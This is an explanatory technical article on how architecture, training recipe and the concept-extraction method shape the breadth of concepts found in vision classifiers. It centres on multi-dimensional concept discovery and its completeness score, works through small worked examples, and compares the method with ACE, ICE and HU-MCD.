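# How training recipes and architecture shape the granularity of concepts learned by vision networks

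## What a concept is in a vision network, and what makes it broad or narrow

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "police van" or "golden retriever". The network computes these scores through many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers who study these activations use the word "concept" for a direction, subspace or cluster among them that responds to a recurring visual pattern, such as a wheel, a whole car or a stretch of road.

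An ordinary classifier forms concepts while learning its task, and these need not match any word. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) found that definitions of a concept vary across the field, and that most work starts from notions that language can describe: objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes. A pattern inside a network may match one of these, cover several, or cover only part of one. Such differences are usually described with the words "broad" and "narrow", which cover several properties that have little to do with each other. Distinguishing these properties requires some idea of where in a network the concepts are located.

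### A car on its way through two kinds of network

A convolutional network might receive a colour photograph of a red car on a street, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. It processes the photograph with filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern. Each filter's sums form a grid called a feature map, and later layers apply their own filters to the maps from earlier layers.

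A standard example is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Its shortcut connections add the input of each block of layers to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The first layer has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. Four stages follow. Each stage after the first halves the height and width of the feature maps and doubles their number, from 256 maps of 56 by 56 positions to 512 of 28 by 28, then 1,024 of 14 by 14, then 2,048 of 7 by 7.

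Each of the 49 positions in that last grid has one value in each of the 2,048 maps, and together these 2,048 values form a feature vector. The photograph of the car therefore has 49 feature vectors. Each corresponds to a cell of 32 by 32 pixels, though its values also depend on the surroundings of that cell. One vector may lie over the front wheel, another over the door, and another over the asphalt. An analyst looking for concepts in the last layer starts with these vectors.

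Two simple steps turn them into a score. The first is global average pooling, which replaces the 49 feature vectors by their average. *Network In Network* (2013), which proposed this step, notes that it sums out the spatial information: after pooling, the network has no record of where in the picture the wheel was. The second step is a linear classifier. Each class has a weight vector *w*, also 2,048 numbers long, and a constant *b*, and the class score is

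score = *w* · (average of the feature vectors) + *b*.

Averages and dot products are both linear, so the score for a car class equals the average of *w* · φ over the 49 feature vectors φ, plus *b*. Each location therefore contributes exactly *w* · φ / 49 to the score, which depends only on the part of its feature vector that lies along *w*.

A vision transformer instead starts by cutting the photograph into patches. In the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues proposed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches for the car. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector (of 768 numbers in the ViT-Base model), and the network adds a position embedding, a second vector that encodes where the patch came from. The vectors then pass through layers of self-attention. Each layer updates every patch vector with a weighted mixture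 of all the patch vectors, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. The patch over the wheel can thus draw on the patch over the headlight from the first layer on, while a filter in the first layer of ResNet-50 spans 7 pixels. The network processes one extra vector, the class token, alongside the patches, and the classifier uses only that vector. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stress that a convolutional network has locality built into every layer, whereas a vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data.

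The Swin transformer, which Liu, Lin and colleagues described in *Swin Transformer* (2021), sits between the two. It starts with a 56 by 56 grid of patches, each 4 by 4 pixels, and restricts self-attention to windows of 7 by 7 patches. The next layer shifts the windows by three patches so that information can cross the old borders. Between stages the network merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one, shrinking the grid from 56 positions a side to 28, 14 and finally 7, when a single window covers the whole image. Average pooling and a linear classifier follow, as in ResNet-50.

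Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, applied the same analysis to two differently trained ResNet-50 models and a Swin transformer. They could do this because in all three models the last grid of feature vectors passes only through linear steps. Drawing a concept back onto the photograph also requires assuming that the vector at a given position still describes that part of the picture, and this assumption is weaker for the transformer. Lee and colleagues point out that vision transformers break the direct tie between units and image locations. Vielhaben and colleagues argue that the tie re-emerges during training, and cite attention maps that focus on objects. The issue has some practical importance because transformers have increasingly replaced convolutional networks for most vision tasks, sometimes in hybrids of the two, according to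 *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026).

### Architecture, training recipe and training signal

Everything described so far is part of the architecture, which determines the computations, their order and the sizes of the grids they run on. The values of the weights come from training, and the training recipe is the set of choices that governs it. The recipe includes the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces; data augmentation, which randomly changes the training images, for example by cropping them, flipping them or blending two together; and regularisation, which discourages the network from memorising. It also includes the optimiser, which is the rule for updating the weights, and the schedule, which sets how long training runs and how the step size falls.

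*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) treats a model's accuracy as a function of its architecture, training setting and measurement noise. The paper keeps the ResNet-50 architecture fixed and changes only the training setting. Widely used ResNet-50 weights from the software library PyTorch, trained with 90 passes through the images and light augmentation, reach 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of 1,000 image classes. The most demanding new recipe makes 600 passes, blends images together, treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and reaches 80.4%.

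Their formula also shows why comparing concepts requires care. The best recipe for one architecture may not be the best for another, so giving two architectures the same recipe does not make the comparison fair. N is also always present. When Wightman and colleagues repeated one recipe with 100 different random seeds, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. That variation is small, but two runs with the same accuracy could still differ in their concepts.

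The training signal is what the network learns to predict. For the networks above, it is a class label. Other networks learn to match pictures with captions, to give similar outputs for two altered views of one picture, or to fill in hidden pixels. Changing the signal usually also changes parts of the recipe, especially the loss, so the signal's effect is hard to isolate.

### From "where" to "what"

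The older way to explain a classifier's decision is a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced the score. For the red car, the heatmap might highlight the lower half of the body, but it wouldn't show whether the round shape of the wheels, the red paint, or the edge between car and road raised the score.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes a ResNet-50 that labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". A heatmap locates the region that influenced the decision but does not explain the mistake. The paper's concept method traces the decision to two patterns, named "dirt" and "ski pants", because training photographs of shovels often contain dirt, or people in winter trousers clearing snow from a driveway. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reports that heatmaps were enough for real users to spot biases in simple settings, but were of little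 use for understanding a model in complex ones.

In concept-based explanation, an analyst runs many images through the network, collects feature vectors from a chosen layer and searches them for structure. Some methods check for concepts that a person has specified in advance with labelled examples, while others search without labels and a person names the results afterwards. Methods that search without labels usually require the analyst to set the concept count, the number of concepts to extract. The choice of layer also matters. Fel and colleagues argue that activations from images of one class increasingly merge towards the end of a classifier, so patterns that are distinct in an earlier layer can blend into one.

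Methods also differ in the mathematical form they give a concept, which may be a single unit of the network, a direction that combines many units, a cluster of similar feature vectors, or a subspace spanned by several directions. A person then looks at the images with the strongest responses and chooses a name such as "wheel", so the name is an interpretation.

### Four properties behind "broad" and "narrow"

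Spatial extent is how much of an image a concept covers when it is active. To measure it, researchers can score how strongly each of the 49 feature vectors in a 7 by 7 grid expresses the concept, then count the positions above a threshold. They choose the threshold, and a lower one always gives at least as large an extent. Vielhaben and colleagues, for example, draw outlines at both 0.5 and 0.4, on a scale where 1 is the length of the longest feature vector in the image. On this grid, a concept can't cover less than one cell, which is about 2% of the image.

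A concept's semantic generality is the range of objects or classes it responds to. *FaCT* (2025) measures this with an entropy over class labels. A concept that responds to a single ImageNet class scores 0, and one that responds evenly to all 1,000 scores log(1000), or about 6.9. A concept that responds evenly to ten kinds of vehicle would score about 2.3. In *FaCT*'s examples, "Fox head" is class-specific, while "Fur" and "White shirt" are not. *FaCT* measures the spatial size of concepts separately.

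Subspace dimension is the number of independent directions that make up one concept. A single direction can express only more or less of one thing, so a few directions together better describe visual properties that vary in several ways at once. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) extracts concepts as blocks of three directions from DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels, and finds some that vary with the lighting of a scene across different objects. Dimension measures variation among feature vectors, not area in the image, so a concept that never covers more than one cell can still have a high dimension.

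Unlike the rest, completeness describes a set of concepts, relative to one class. The completeness score η is the share of the squared length of the class's weight vector that lies in the space spanned by the concepts. If η is near 1, the concepts capture nearly everything in the feature vectors that can change the score for that class. If it is near 0, the concepts may still be real patterns, but the classifier barely uses them for this class.

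A concept can be broad in one of these properties and narrow in another, as the red car shows. A concept for red surfaces would cover the bonnet, the doors and the roof in this photograph, perhaps 20 of the 49 cells, so its spatial extent is large. It is also very general, since it responds to fire engines, strawberries and stop signs. One direction may be enough to represent it, because a surface is just more or less red. Cars come in every colour, so the weight vector for a car class may have almost no component along that direction, and the concept would then add almost nothing to completeness. A concept for the tailgate of an estate car could cover only a few cells and respond to only one or two classes, yet need several directions for different viewing angles and account for a large share of the weight vector.

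Published comparisons do not always separate a concept's spatial extent from its semantic generality. Vielhaben and colleagues judge breadth by eye, from how much of the image a concept appears to cover, which is a judgement about spatial extent. Yet they also call one network's concepts "narrow and thus specific", which comes close to a claim about semantic generality. Their method accepts images from any mix of classes, but they extract concepts from one class at a time, so their results cannot show how a concept responds to other classes.

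### Fragments in the network and fragments from the method

Fragmentation is the splitting of what a person would call one concept into several. The definition depends on human judgement, so a split is not necessarily a fault. Separating tyres from hubcaps, for example, may be useful to a network. Finding out what caused a split is more pressing than deciding whether it is a fault.

Sometimes the network itself splits a concept into pieces. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) test whether the change from clean to dirty corresponds to the same direction in a network's activations for a kitchen as for a carpet. They match clean and dirty images within each setting and compare the differences between their activations. If the differences are consistent among kitchens and among carpets, but the kitchen direction fits the carpets no better than chance,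 the network represents "dirty" in separate pieces, which they call fragmented linearity. They chose the concept and labelled the images beforehand, so no extraction algorithm determined the number of pieces.

In other cases, the extraction method splits the concept. Fel and colleagues criticise an earlier technique that treated grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as two concepts only because of how it arranged the data. Methods that allow only one direction per concept have to split any concept whose subspace has more than one dimension, and Vielhaben and colleagues report such splitting in a competing one-dimensional method.

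Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, have a further weakness on images. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, show that the usual training objective treats the patches of an image as unrelated. Its value stays the same if the patches are shuffled together with their dictionary entries. The objective therefore does not favor one entry that covers a whole car door over several that cover scattered bits of it, so the map of a "door" concept can have holes.

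Dictionary size also affects how broad a concept appears. A concept from a small dictionary tends to split into finer ones in a larger dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that the method cannot avoid this for concepts arranged in a hierarchy, whatever the network does, so such results partly reflect the method's assumptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a dictionary with too few entries merges concepts that tend to occur together. That review also explains that a dictionary can reconstruct the activations well and still divide them differently from the network, so determining whether the network or the dictionary fragmented a concept takes separate evidence about the network itself.

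The question is which of these properties change, and by how much, when the training recipe, architecture, training signal or concept count changes. Changing any of the first three produces a different network. Changing the concept count only changes how the same network is described, but it may still alter how large, general and fragmented the concepts appear. Even using the same count for two networks may not make the comparison fair, because five concepts can cover all the relevant activations in one network but only a small part of them in the other. A difference in the spatial extent of concepts between two ResNet-50 models could therefore come from their training recipes, from how well the extraction setting suits each model, or from both.

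## How multi-dimensional concept discovery finds concepts and scores their completeness

Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD) takes a trained classifier and a set of images. It returns a few subspaces of the network's last feature layer and a score for how much of the classifier they cover. Vielhaben and colleagues tried it on ten ImageNet classes, including beach wagon, police van, golden retriever and zebra. The analyst has to choose a clustering algorithm and a number of clusters, and both choices affect how broad the concepts look.

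### From feature vectors to subspaces

The analyst runs the chosen images through the network and draws a random sample of their feature vectors, without recording which image or position each vector came from. The analyst then sorts the vectors into groups, one for each concept.

Grouping vectors by distance suits concepts poorly, because a faint wheel and a clear wheel may produce vectors that point the same way but lie far apart because their lengths differ greatly. *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2012) notes that, in general, data in a subspace often spread out arbitrarily instead of gathering around a centre, so clustering by distance can miss the subspace. It instead uses a property called self-expressiveness, which means that a vector in a subspace of *d* dimensions equals some weighted sum of *d* other vectors from the same subspace. Searching for the weighted sum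 with the fewest terms should therefore, under favourable conditions, pick out vectors from the same subspace.

Write Φ for the matrix whose columns are the sampled feature vectors. For each vector φᵢ, the algorithm looks for a list of coefficients *r*, most of them zero, such that

φᵢ ≈ Φ*r*, with the *i*-th coefficient fixed at 0.

The fixed zero stops a vector from explaining itself. MCD finds the coefficients with a method by You, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Oracle Based Active Set Algorithm for Scalable Elastic Net Subspace Clustering*, which minimises

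λ‖*r*‖₁ + ((1 − λ)/2)‖*r*‖₂² + (γ/2)‖φᵢ − Φ*r*‖₂².

The first term adds up the absolute values of the coefficients and pushes most of them to exactly zero. The second adds up their squares and spreads the weight over more vectors, while the third penalises a poor reconstruction of φᵢ. The parameter λ sets the balance between the first two terms. With λ close to 1, each vector has links to only a few others. These links rarely join different subspaces, but there may be too few to hold one subspace together, and You and colleagues warn that it can then break into several clusters. With λ close to 0, the links are dense and may join subspaces that ought to stay apart. Vielhaben and colleagues set γ, which does not control this trade-off, to 10 and report that values from 5 to 50 make little difference.

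The method then discards outliers, which are vectors whose coefficients have a large total size because they are hard to reproduce from the other vectors. It sets the cut-off at the 75th percentile, which removes about a quarter of the sample before clustering. A pattern that occurs in only a few images may therefore never become a concept.

Spectral clustering then links each pair of vectors *i* and *j* with strength |*r*ᵢⱼ| + |*r*ⱼᵢ| and divides the resulting network into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. The analyst either fixes the number of groups or determines it from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links.

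To turn each group of vectors from particular images into a concept that applies to new ones, MCD runs principal component analysis (PCA) on the group. PCA finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the vectors vary along each one. A heuristic from 1971 estimates how many of these directions are needed to describe the group, and those directions span the concept. One concept may have 30 dimensions and another 60.

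The concepts almost never fill the feature space, so MCD gathers every direction perpendicular to all of them into one more subspace, the orthogonal complement. In a typical result for the ResNet-50 trained with the newer, improved recipe, the concepts take up about 212 of the 2,048 dimensions, and the orthogonal complement takes up the other nine tenths or so.

### Where a concept appears and what it contributes

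With the subspaces in place, the method can split any feature vector into one part per concept plus a part in the complement. Three dimensions are enough to show how. Suppose concept A is the line through (1,0,0), concept B is the line through (1,1,0), and the feature vector at some position of a photograph is φ = (3,1,0). Then

(3,1,0) = 2 · (1,0,0) + 1 · (1,1,0).

The part for A is (2,0,0), with length 2. The part for B is (1,1,0), with length 1.41. The complement is the third axis, and φ has no component along it.

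The method calculates these lengths at every position and divides them by the length of the longest feature vector in the image to form the concept activation map. If φ is the longest, with length 3.16, A has an activation of 0.63 at this position and B has 0.45. An outline drawn at 0.5 would include the position only for A, while an outline at 0.4 would include it for both. The method enlarges the map to the size of the photograph by interpolation. The test images with the highest activation at any single position serve as the concept's prototypes.

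An activation map shows that a pattern is present but not whether it affects the decision. To measure that effect, the method takes the dot product of each part with the weight vector *w* of a class. With *w* = (2,1,2), concept A contributes (2,0,0) · (2,1,2) = 4 and concept B contributes (1,1,0) · (2,1,2) = 3. Their sum, 7, equals φ · *w*, the class score (or logit) at this position without the constant *b*. A concept's contributions at all positions form its concept relevance map, and the average of the map is the concept's share of the score for the whole image. The shares of all the concepts and the complement always add up to the full score minus *b*. Vielhaben and colleagues call this a completeness relation.

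In their main example, the improved-recipe ResNet-50 correctly labels a photograph of a police van. MCD returns five concepts, which they tentatively name windows and livery, livery, blue lights, building, and tyres. The first two contribute most of the score, and only the complement, which mainly covers the background, counts against the class. Across the test images of all ten classes, the positive part of a concept's relevance map correlates with its activation map at 0.45 on average, so one map cannot replace the other.

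When concepts are not perpendicular to each other, a vector can activate a concept that it is at right angles to. For example, the vector (0,1,0) is perpendicular to concept A, but the only way to build it from the two concepts is −1 · (1,0,0) + 1 · (1,1,0), where the first term is A's activation and is as long as the vector itself. A concept's activation map therefore depends on which other concepts are in the set, and extracting one more concept can change how much of the image the existing ones appear to cover.

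The split also has to be unique. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that any two concepts share only the zero vector, and they never saw a violation. But uniqueness requires the stricter condition that each concept shares only the zero vector with the combined span of all the others. For example, three different lines through the origin of a plane meet only there, but a vector in that plane can be split among them in infinitely many ways. The concepts take up about 212 of the space's 2,048 dimensions, so the stricter condition should normally hold too.

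### The completeness score

The relevances always add up, even for useless concepts, because the complement absorbs whatever the concepts miss. The completeness score η measures how much it has to absorb. Write *w*⊥ for the part of the class's weight vector that lies in the complement. Then

η = 1 − |*w*⊥|² / |*w*|².

In the example, concepts A and B span the plane of the first two axes, so *w* = (2,1,2) splits into (2,1,0) inside the plane and *w*⊥ = (0,0,2) outside it. The squared lengths are |*w*|² = 9 and |*w*⊥|² = 4, so η = 1 − 4/9 = 5/9, or about 0.56.

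The two concepts account for the entire score of 7 for φ = (3,1,0) even though η is 5/9, because η describes the classifier's weights, not the images. If no photograph produced a feature vector with a component along the third axis, the large weight there would never affect a decision, but η would still be 5/9.

An earlier score, from *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019), avoids this problem. It measures how well the classifier still works when it receives only the concept scores of each image. Yeh, Kim and colleagues train a small network to rebuild the activations from those scores, feed the result into the rest of the classifier, and compare its accuracy with the original, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both. This score can change very abruptly. In a constructed case where the model's output depends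 on whether an odd number of features are present, leaving out a single feature reduces completeness from 1 to 0. The score also depends on the test images and on how well the extra network trains. η depends on neither, since it is computed directly from the weights, but it is less informative about actual predictions.

η is also limited because it depends only on the combined span of the concepts. Any two sets of concepts that span the same space have the same η, however they divide it, so a high score is not evidence that the concepts divide the space well.

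### What a random subspace would score

Vielhaben and colleagues do not compare η with the value expected by chance, although the calculation would be short.

Suppose the concepts together span *D* dimensions of a feature space with *F* dimensions, and replace them with a subspace of the same size in a random orientation. Turning the subspace at random while *w* stays fixed has the same effect as turning *w* at random while the subspace stays fixed. So let the subspace consist of the first *D* axes, and give *w* length 1 and a random direction. The squares of its *F* coordinates add up to 1. No axis is special, so each square averages 1/*F*. The first *D* of them therefore average

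expected η = *D* / *F*.

For 212 dimensions, this gives 0.10 when *F* = 2,048, as in ResNet-50, and 0.28 when *F* = 768, the value Vielhaben and colleagues give for their Swin transformer. Individual random subspaces differ from these averages by only about 0.01 and 0.02 respectively (one standard deviation). An η of 0.5 is thus about five times the chance level in the larger space but less than twice the chance level in the smaller one, which matters when comparing the two architectures at equal η.

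A random subspace is an easy baseline to beat, however, because feature vectors from real images do not point in random directions. A subspace fitted to them will usually capture much more of *w* than a random one, even if the vectors are not sensibly grouped into concepts. PCA applied to all the vectors at once is a harder baseline, and Vielhaben and colleagues include it among their alternatives.

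### Older methods, and how the choice of method sets breadth

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) shows that many extraction methods approximate the matrix of activations as a product *ZD* and differ in the constraints they impose. The rows of *D* are concept directions, and *Z* records how strongly each sample expresses each concept. One method allows each sample only one concept, another requires perpendicular directions, and a third forbids negative numbers. A sparse autoencoder limits how many concepts a sample may use at once. Changing the constraint can change the concepts found in the same network.

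The single-concept constraint applies to ACE, which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. ACE starts with images rather than feature vectors, cutting each of about 50 images of a class into 15, 50 and 80 patches of similar-looking pixels to capture objects, parts and textures at different resolutions. It then resizes each patch to a full image, runs it through the network, clusters the resulting activations and discards outliers. A separate score, TCAV, estimates how often moving the activations towards a concept raises the class score. Vielhaben and colleagues object that the network does not influence where the images are cut, and that resizing distorts shapes and erases the scale of each patch.

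ICE works on feature vectors instead of patches. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020), Zhang, Madumal and colleagues compared three ways of finding the directions: k-means clustering, which groups vectors around centres; PCA; and non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds each feature vector by adding parts and never subtracting them. PCA preserved the network's predictions best, but people could make little sense of its concepts. Participants saw a highlighted region and chose the matching concept from five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they chose correctly 74.4% of the time with the non-negative method, 66.3% with k-means and 37.8% with PCA. The difference between the first two could be due to chance, but PCA was clearly worse. Zhang and colleagues therefore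 recommend the non-negative method.

Vielhaben and colleagues use the PCA version to represent ICE, so their comparison does not cover ICE at its best. They also test two variants of their own method. One replaces sparse subspace clustering with k-means, and the other keeps the original concepts but rotates them until they are all perpendicular. They give each method except ACE, which has no completeness score, as many concepts as it needs to reach a score of η = 0.5 for the improved-recipe ResNet-50, and average the results over the ten classes.

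Multi-dimensional concept discovery measures how far apart two concepts are with a scaled Grassmann distance, which is built from principal angles. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and later angles are found the same way. There are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. The scaled distance is the square root of the average squared angle. It is 0 if one subspace lies inside the other and π/2, or 1.57, if they are perpendicular. Concepts A and B in the example are single lines 45 degrees apart, so their distance is 0.79.

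| Method | Mean dimensions per concept | Mean number of concepts | Total dimensions (product of the two means) | Mean Grassmann distance | Breadth judged by eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD with sparse subspace clustering | 44.2 | 4.8 | 212 | 1.19 | medium broad |
| The same, made perpendicular | 44.2 | 4.8 | 212 | 1.57 | one broad, the rest narrow |
| MCD with k-means | 74.7 | 2.7 | 202 | 0.83 | very broad |
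| PCA (ICE variant) | 1 | 146.7 | 147 | 1.57 | one broad, the rest narrow |
| ACE | 1 | not available | not available | not available | medium broad |

Every row uses the same network and, where it applies, the same η. Yet k-means finds two or three very broad concepts per class, while PCA finds about 147, nearly all of them narrow. Because the results can differ this much between methods, attributing broad or narrow concepts to a network's training requires caution.

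Vielhaben and colleagues cite as an advantage of their method that PCA needs 30 times as many concepts to reach the same completeness. The advantage seems more modest when total dimensions are compared, since PCA covers half of the weight vector with about 147 directions, while sparse subspace clustering uses about 212. Sparse subspace clustering needs fewer concepts because each is a much larger subspace. Whether five concepts of 44 dimensions are easier to understand than 147 single directions depends on whether each subspace corresponds to something a person can recognise.

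The distances can also mislead without a baseline. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, two random subspaces of 44 dimensions would be about 1.45 apart, because most pairs of directions in so large a space are nearly perpendicular. The concepts from sparse subspace clustering are closer together, at 1.19. They come from images of one class and appear to share some directions.

### Deleting concepts from an image

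If a concept matters to the network, removing it from an image should make the prediction less accurate. Ghorbani and colleagues based a test called "smallest destroying concepts" on this idea. They removed the most important concepts from 1,000 images, one after another. Once they had removed the top five, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly.

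Vielhaben and colleagues adapted the test to compare methods. They assign every position in an image to the concept with the highest activation there, which turns overlapping maps into separate regions. They then delete one region at a time, starting with the one that contributes most to the class score. They fill each hole with a standard algorithm that continues the surrounding colours, so that the result still resembles a photograph. Finally, they plot accuracy against the fraction of pixels deleted. Plotting it against the number of concepts would favour methods whose concepts cover more of the image.

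A steep fall in accuracy as concepts are removed should indicate that the method has found what the network relies on. But a method could get the steepest possible fall by putting the whole object into one concept, which is no more informative than an ordinary heatmap. PCA and the perpendicular variant came close to this. Accuracy fell when the first concept was removed and then stayed level, because the remaining concepts had almost no effect. Sparse subspace clustering produced a steeper fall than the other two methods, k-means and ACE. On a photograph of a golden retriever, it separated the head from the fur, while the perpendicular methods put both in one concept.

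This is reasonable evidence that the method locates regions the network uses, but weaker evidence that the regions are the right size. If the curve levels off after the first deletion, the method has found only one relevant concept, and Vielhaben and colleagues rule out the two perpendicular methods for this reason. It is harder to tell from the curve when a method has merged only some of the parts that the network keeps separate. ACE is also at a disadvantage because it ranks concepts once for the whole class and cannot adapt the order to each image.

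The three-dimensional example shows why perpendicular concepts behave this way. The perpendicular variant starts with whichever concept captures the largest share of *w*'s squared length. B captures 0.50 and A captures 0.44, so B comes first and keeps its direction. The procedure then turns A from (1,0,0) to the direction (1,−1,0) to make it perpendicular to B, and A now captures only 0.06. For φ = (3,1,0), the relevance of A falls from 4 to 1 and that of B rises from 3 to 6. The sum is still 7 and η is still 5/9, but B now has most of the relevance, although the two concepts were nearly equal before.

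A and B had much in common, and all of it was assigned to the first concept. Something similar probably happens in ResNet-50. The values in its last layer are never negative, so no two feature vectors can be more than 90 degrees apart, and the head and fur of a dog both support the same class. Vielhaben and colleagues likewise suspect that the constraint keeps related concepts from being as similar as they naturally are. If so, the "one broad, the rest narrow" pattern comes from the constraint and doesn't show that the network relies on a single broad concept.

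### Linearity, the last layer and judgement by eye

MCD assumes that concepts are flat subspaces, but a network may arrange a concept along a curve, as it might for the angle of an edge or the viewpoint of a car. Vielhaben and colleagues defend the assumption by their choice of the last feature layer. Only linear steps follow it, so the classifier cannot use any more complicated structure. This is a good argument about what the classifier can use, but it does not establish that the feature vectors are arranged in flat groups, as the clustering step requires. A non-linear successor to MCD drops the assumption.

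A related objection is that sparse subspace clustering assumes each feature vector belongs to one subspace, yet a single cell of the image can contain part of a wheel, some road and a shadow. *Structuring Sparsity* tested a method that makes a similar assumption, using artificial data in which every vector is a sum of several known factors. The method assigned each vector to a single component and explained only 38% of the factors' variance on average. Keeping the subspaces it had learned but allowing several to add up in one vector raised the figure to 88%. The method was not MCD, but the result is relevant because MCD also clusters as if each vector had one concept. MCD then splits each vector among all the concepts, which may correct much of the resulting error.

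The mismatch could also inflate the number of dimensions per concept. *Structuring Sparsity* finds that concepts in DINOv3 occupy two to four dimensions on average, even when its method allows each one 16. MCD's average for the improved-recipe ResNet-50 is 44. These figures do not contradict each other, because the networks and the ways of counting dimensions differ. Still, a cluster of vectors that each mix several patterns would need directions for all of those patterns, which may explain some of the 44 dimensions.

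Because the relevance maps and η rely on the last layer, they cannot be computed for any vision transformer that classifies from a class token. Activation maps are available at any layer. To get relevances at earlier layers, Vielhaben and colleagues propose replacing the rest of the network with a local linear approximation, but do not test this. The approximation would also lose the exact sums that are the method's main attraction.

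The evidence is weakest for breadth. The last column of the table is based on looking at prototypes from three classes (basketball, golden retriever and airliner), and basketball is not among the ten classes used to compute the numbers. The dimensions and Grassmann distances cannot make up for this because they describe the feature space rather than the picture.

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) tested the concepts with 41 participants in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. Much as in the ICE study, participants saw a highlighted region and chose among five concepts from the same class. They chose correctly 31% of the time with MCD and 43% with ACE, although Vielhaben and colleagues had judged both methods "medium broad". Participants found half of the MCD concepts recognisable but had trouble telling concepts apart, since they often gave several concepts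 of one class the same description.

These results undermine the claim that MCD concepts are easy to distinguish by eye, though some of the difficulty may come from how the method draws them. Enlarging a 7 by 7 grid to a full photograph produces blurry blocks that don't follow the edges of objects. The study also required MCD to return at least five concepts for every class. The average at η = 0.5 was 4.8 concepts per class, so MCD probably had to split some classes into more concepts than that target required.

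### Starting from image segments

Grobrügge and colleagues designed their study to test HU-MCD, their own variant of MCD that first segments each image, as ACE does. The segments come from the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on human-annotated masks to outline objects and parts. HU-MCD uses the finest set of segments that each cover at least 1% of the image. It passes each segment through the classifier with a masking technique that ignores activations caused only by the hidden area, which avoids most of the distortion that comes from resizing the segment or painting over the rest of the image. It then proceeds like MCD, with sparse subspace clustering, a PCA basis for each cluster, and the same η. The number of clusters equals the average number of segments per image.

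Participants matched HU-MCD's concepts correctly 70% of the time. HU-MCD also did better than MCD and ACE in a deletion test. Its lead over MCD was smaller in the reverse test, which starts from a fully masked image and reveals one concept at a time. One of its concepts for the class "tailed frog" represents human hands, an accidental association that an analyst would want to know about. HU-MCD is still restricted to the last layer.

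HU-MCD's concepts are clearer but less suited to studying breadth, because the borders between candidate concepts now come from a segmentation model that learned them from people, not from the classifier under study. *ConceptScope* (2025), which presents a rival method based on sparse autoencoders, reports that HU-MCD typically finds coarse concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" but struggles with textures, colours and subtypes. The ConceptScope method separates commercial airplanes from military aircraft, and landing from flying. If two networks differed mainly in how finely they encode texture, HU-MCD could return almost the same concepts for both. MCD's blurry regions are harder to interpret, but their borders come from the network's own activations.

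## How the number of concepts changes their breadth

Like the choice of extraction method, the choice of concept count can make the concepts of one network look broad or narrow.

### Fixing the count or fixing the completeness

An analyst can either fix the number of concepts, n_c, and calculate the resulting completeness score η, or set a target for η and add concepts until the score reaches it. Vielhaben and colleagues took the second approach to compare methods, with a target of 0.5 for each class.

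Fixing the number of concepts, n_c, can give a different result from fixing η, as two hypothetical networks show. Suppose all concepts are perpendicular, so that η is the sum of the selected concepts' shares of a class's squared weight vector. In network P, the two largest concepts hold 0.30 and 0.20, and many tiny ones share the rest. In network Q, ten concepts hold 0.10 each. With n_c fixed at 2, η is 0.50 for P and 0.20 for Q. With η fixed at 0.50, n_c is 2 for P and 5 for Q.

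The number of concepts also affects how large they appear. If the analyst splits a 7 by 7 grid into separate regions for the concepts and the orthogonal complement, as in the deletion test, the 49 positions are divided among n_c + 1 regions. The average region therefore covers 49/(n_c + 1) positions in any network, which is 16.3 for two concepts and 8.2 for five. Q's regions are on average as large as P's under the first rule but half as large under the second, although Q itself has not changed.

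With a clustering method, the two rules can even rank the networks in opposite orders. Clustering assigns every feature vector to a group, so if the analyst asks for two groups, each must hold about five of Q's patterns, and Q's concepts look broader than P's. They look narrower than P's if a method instead extracts the patterns one at a time until η reaches 0.5. The η that merged groups reach depends on how many directions the method keeps for each group. A target for η therefore seems to constrain the total number of dimensions more than the number of concepts, which could explain how sparse subspace clustering reached the same target with 4.8 concepts and PCA with 146.7.

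A fixed η also has a practical drawback, because classes end up with different numbers of concepts. To average the curves from their deletion test over classes, Vielhaben and colleagues could delete only as many concepts as the class with the fewest had.

PCA is convenient for studying the effect of the number of concepts because its directions come in a fixed order. Adding a sixth direction leaves the first five unchanged, and η can only stay level or rise. Clustering starts afresh at every count, so adding a sixth cluster can change the other five, and η can fall slightly.

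### Completeness measured by accuracy

Written as a formula, the accuracy-based score of Yeh and colleagues is

completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the full model − chance accuracy).

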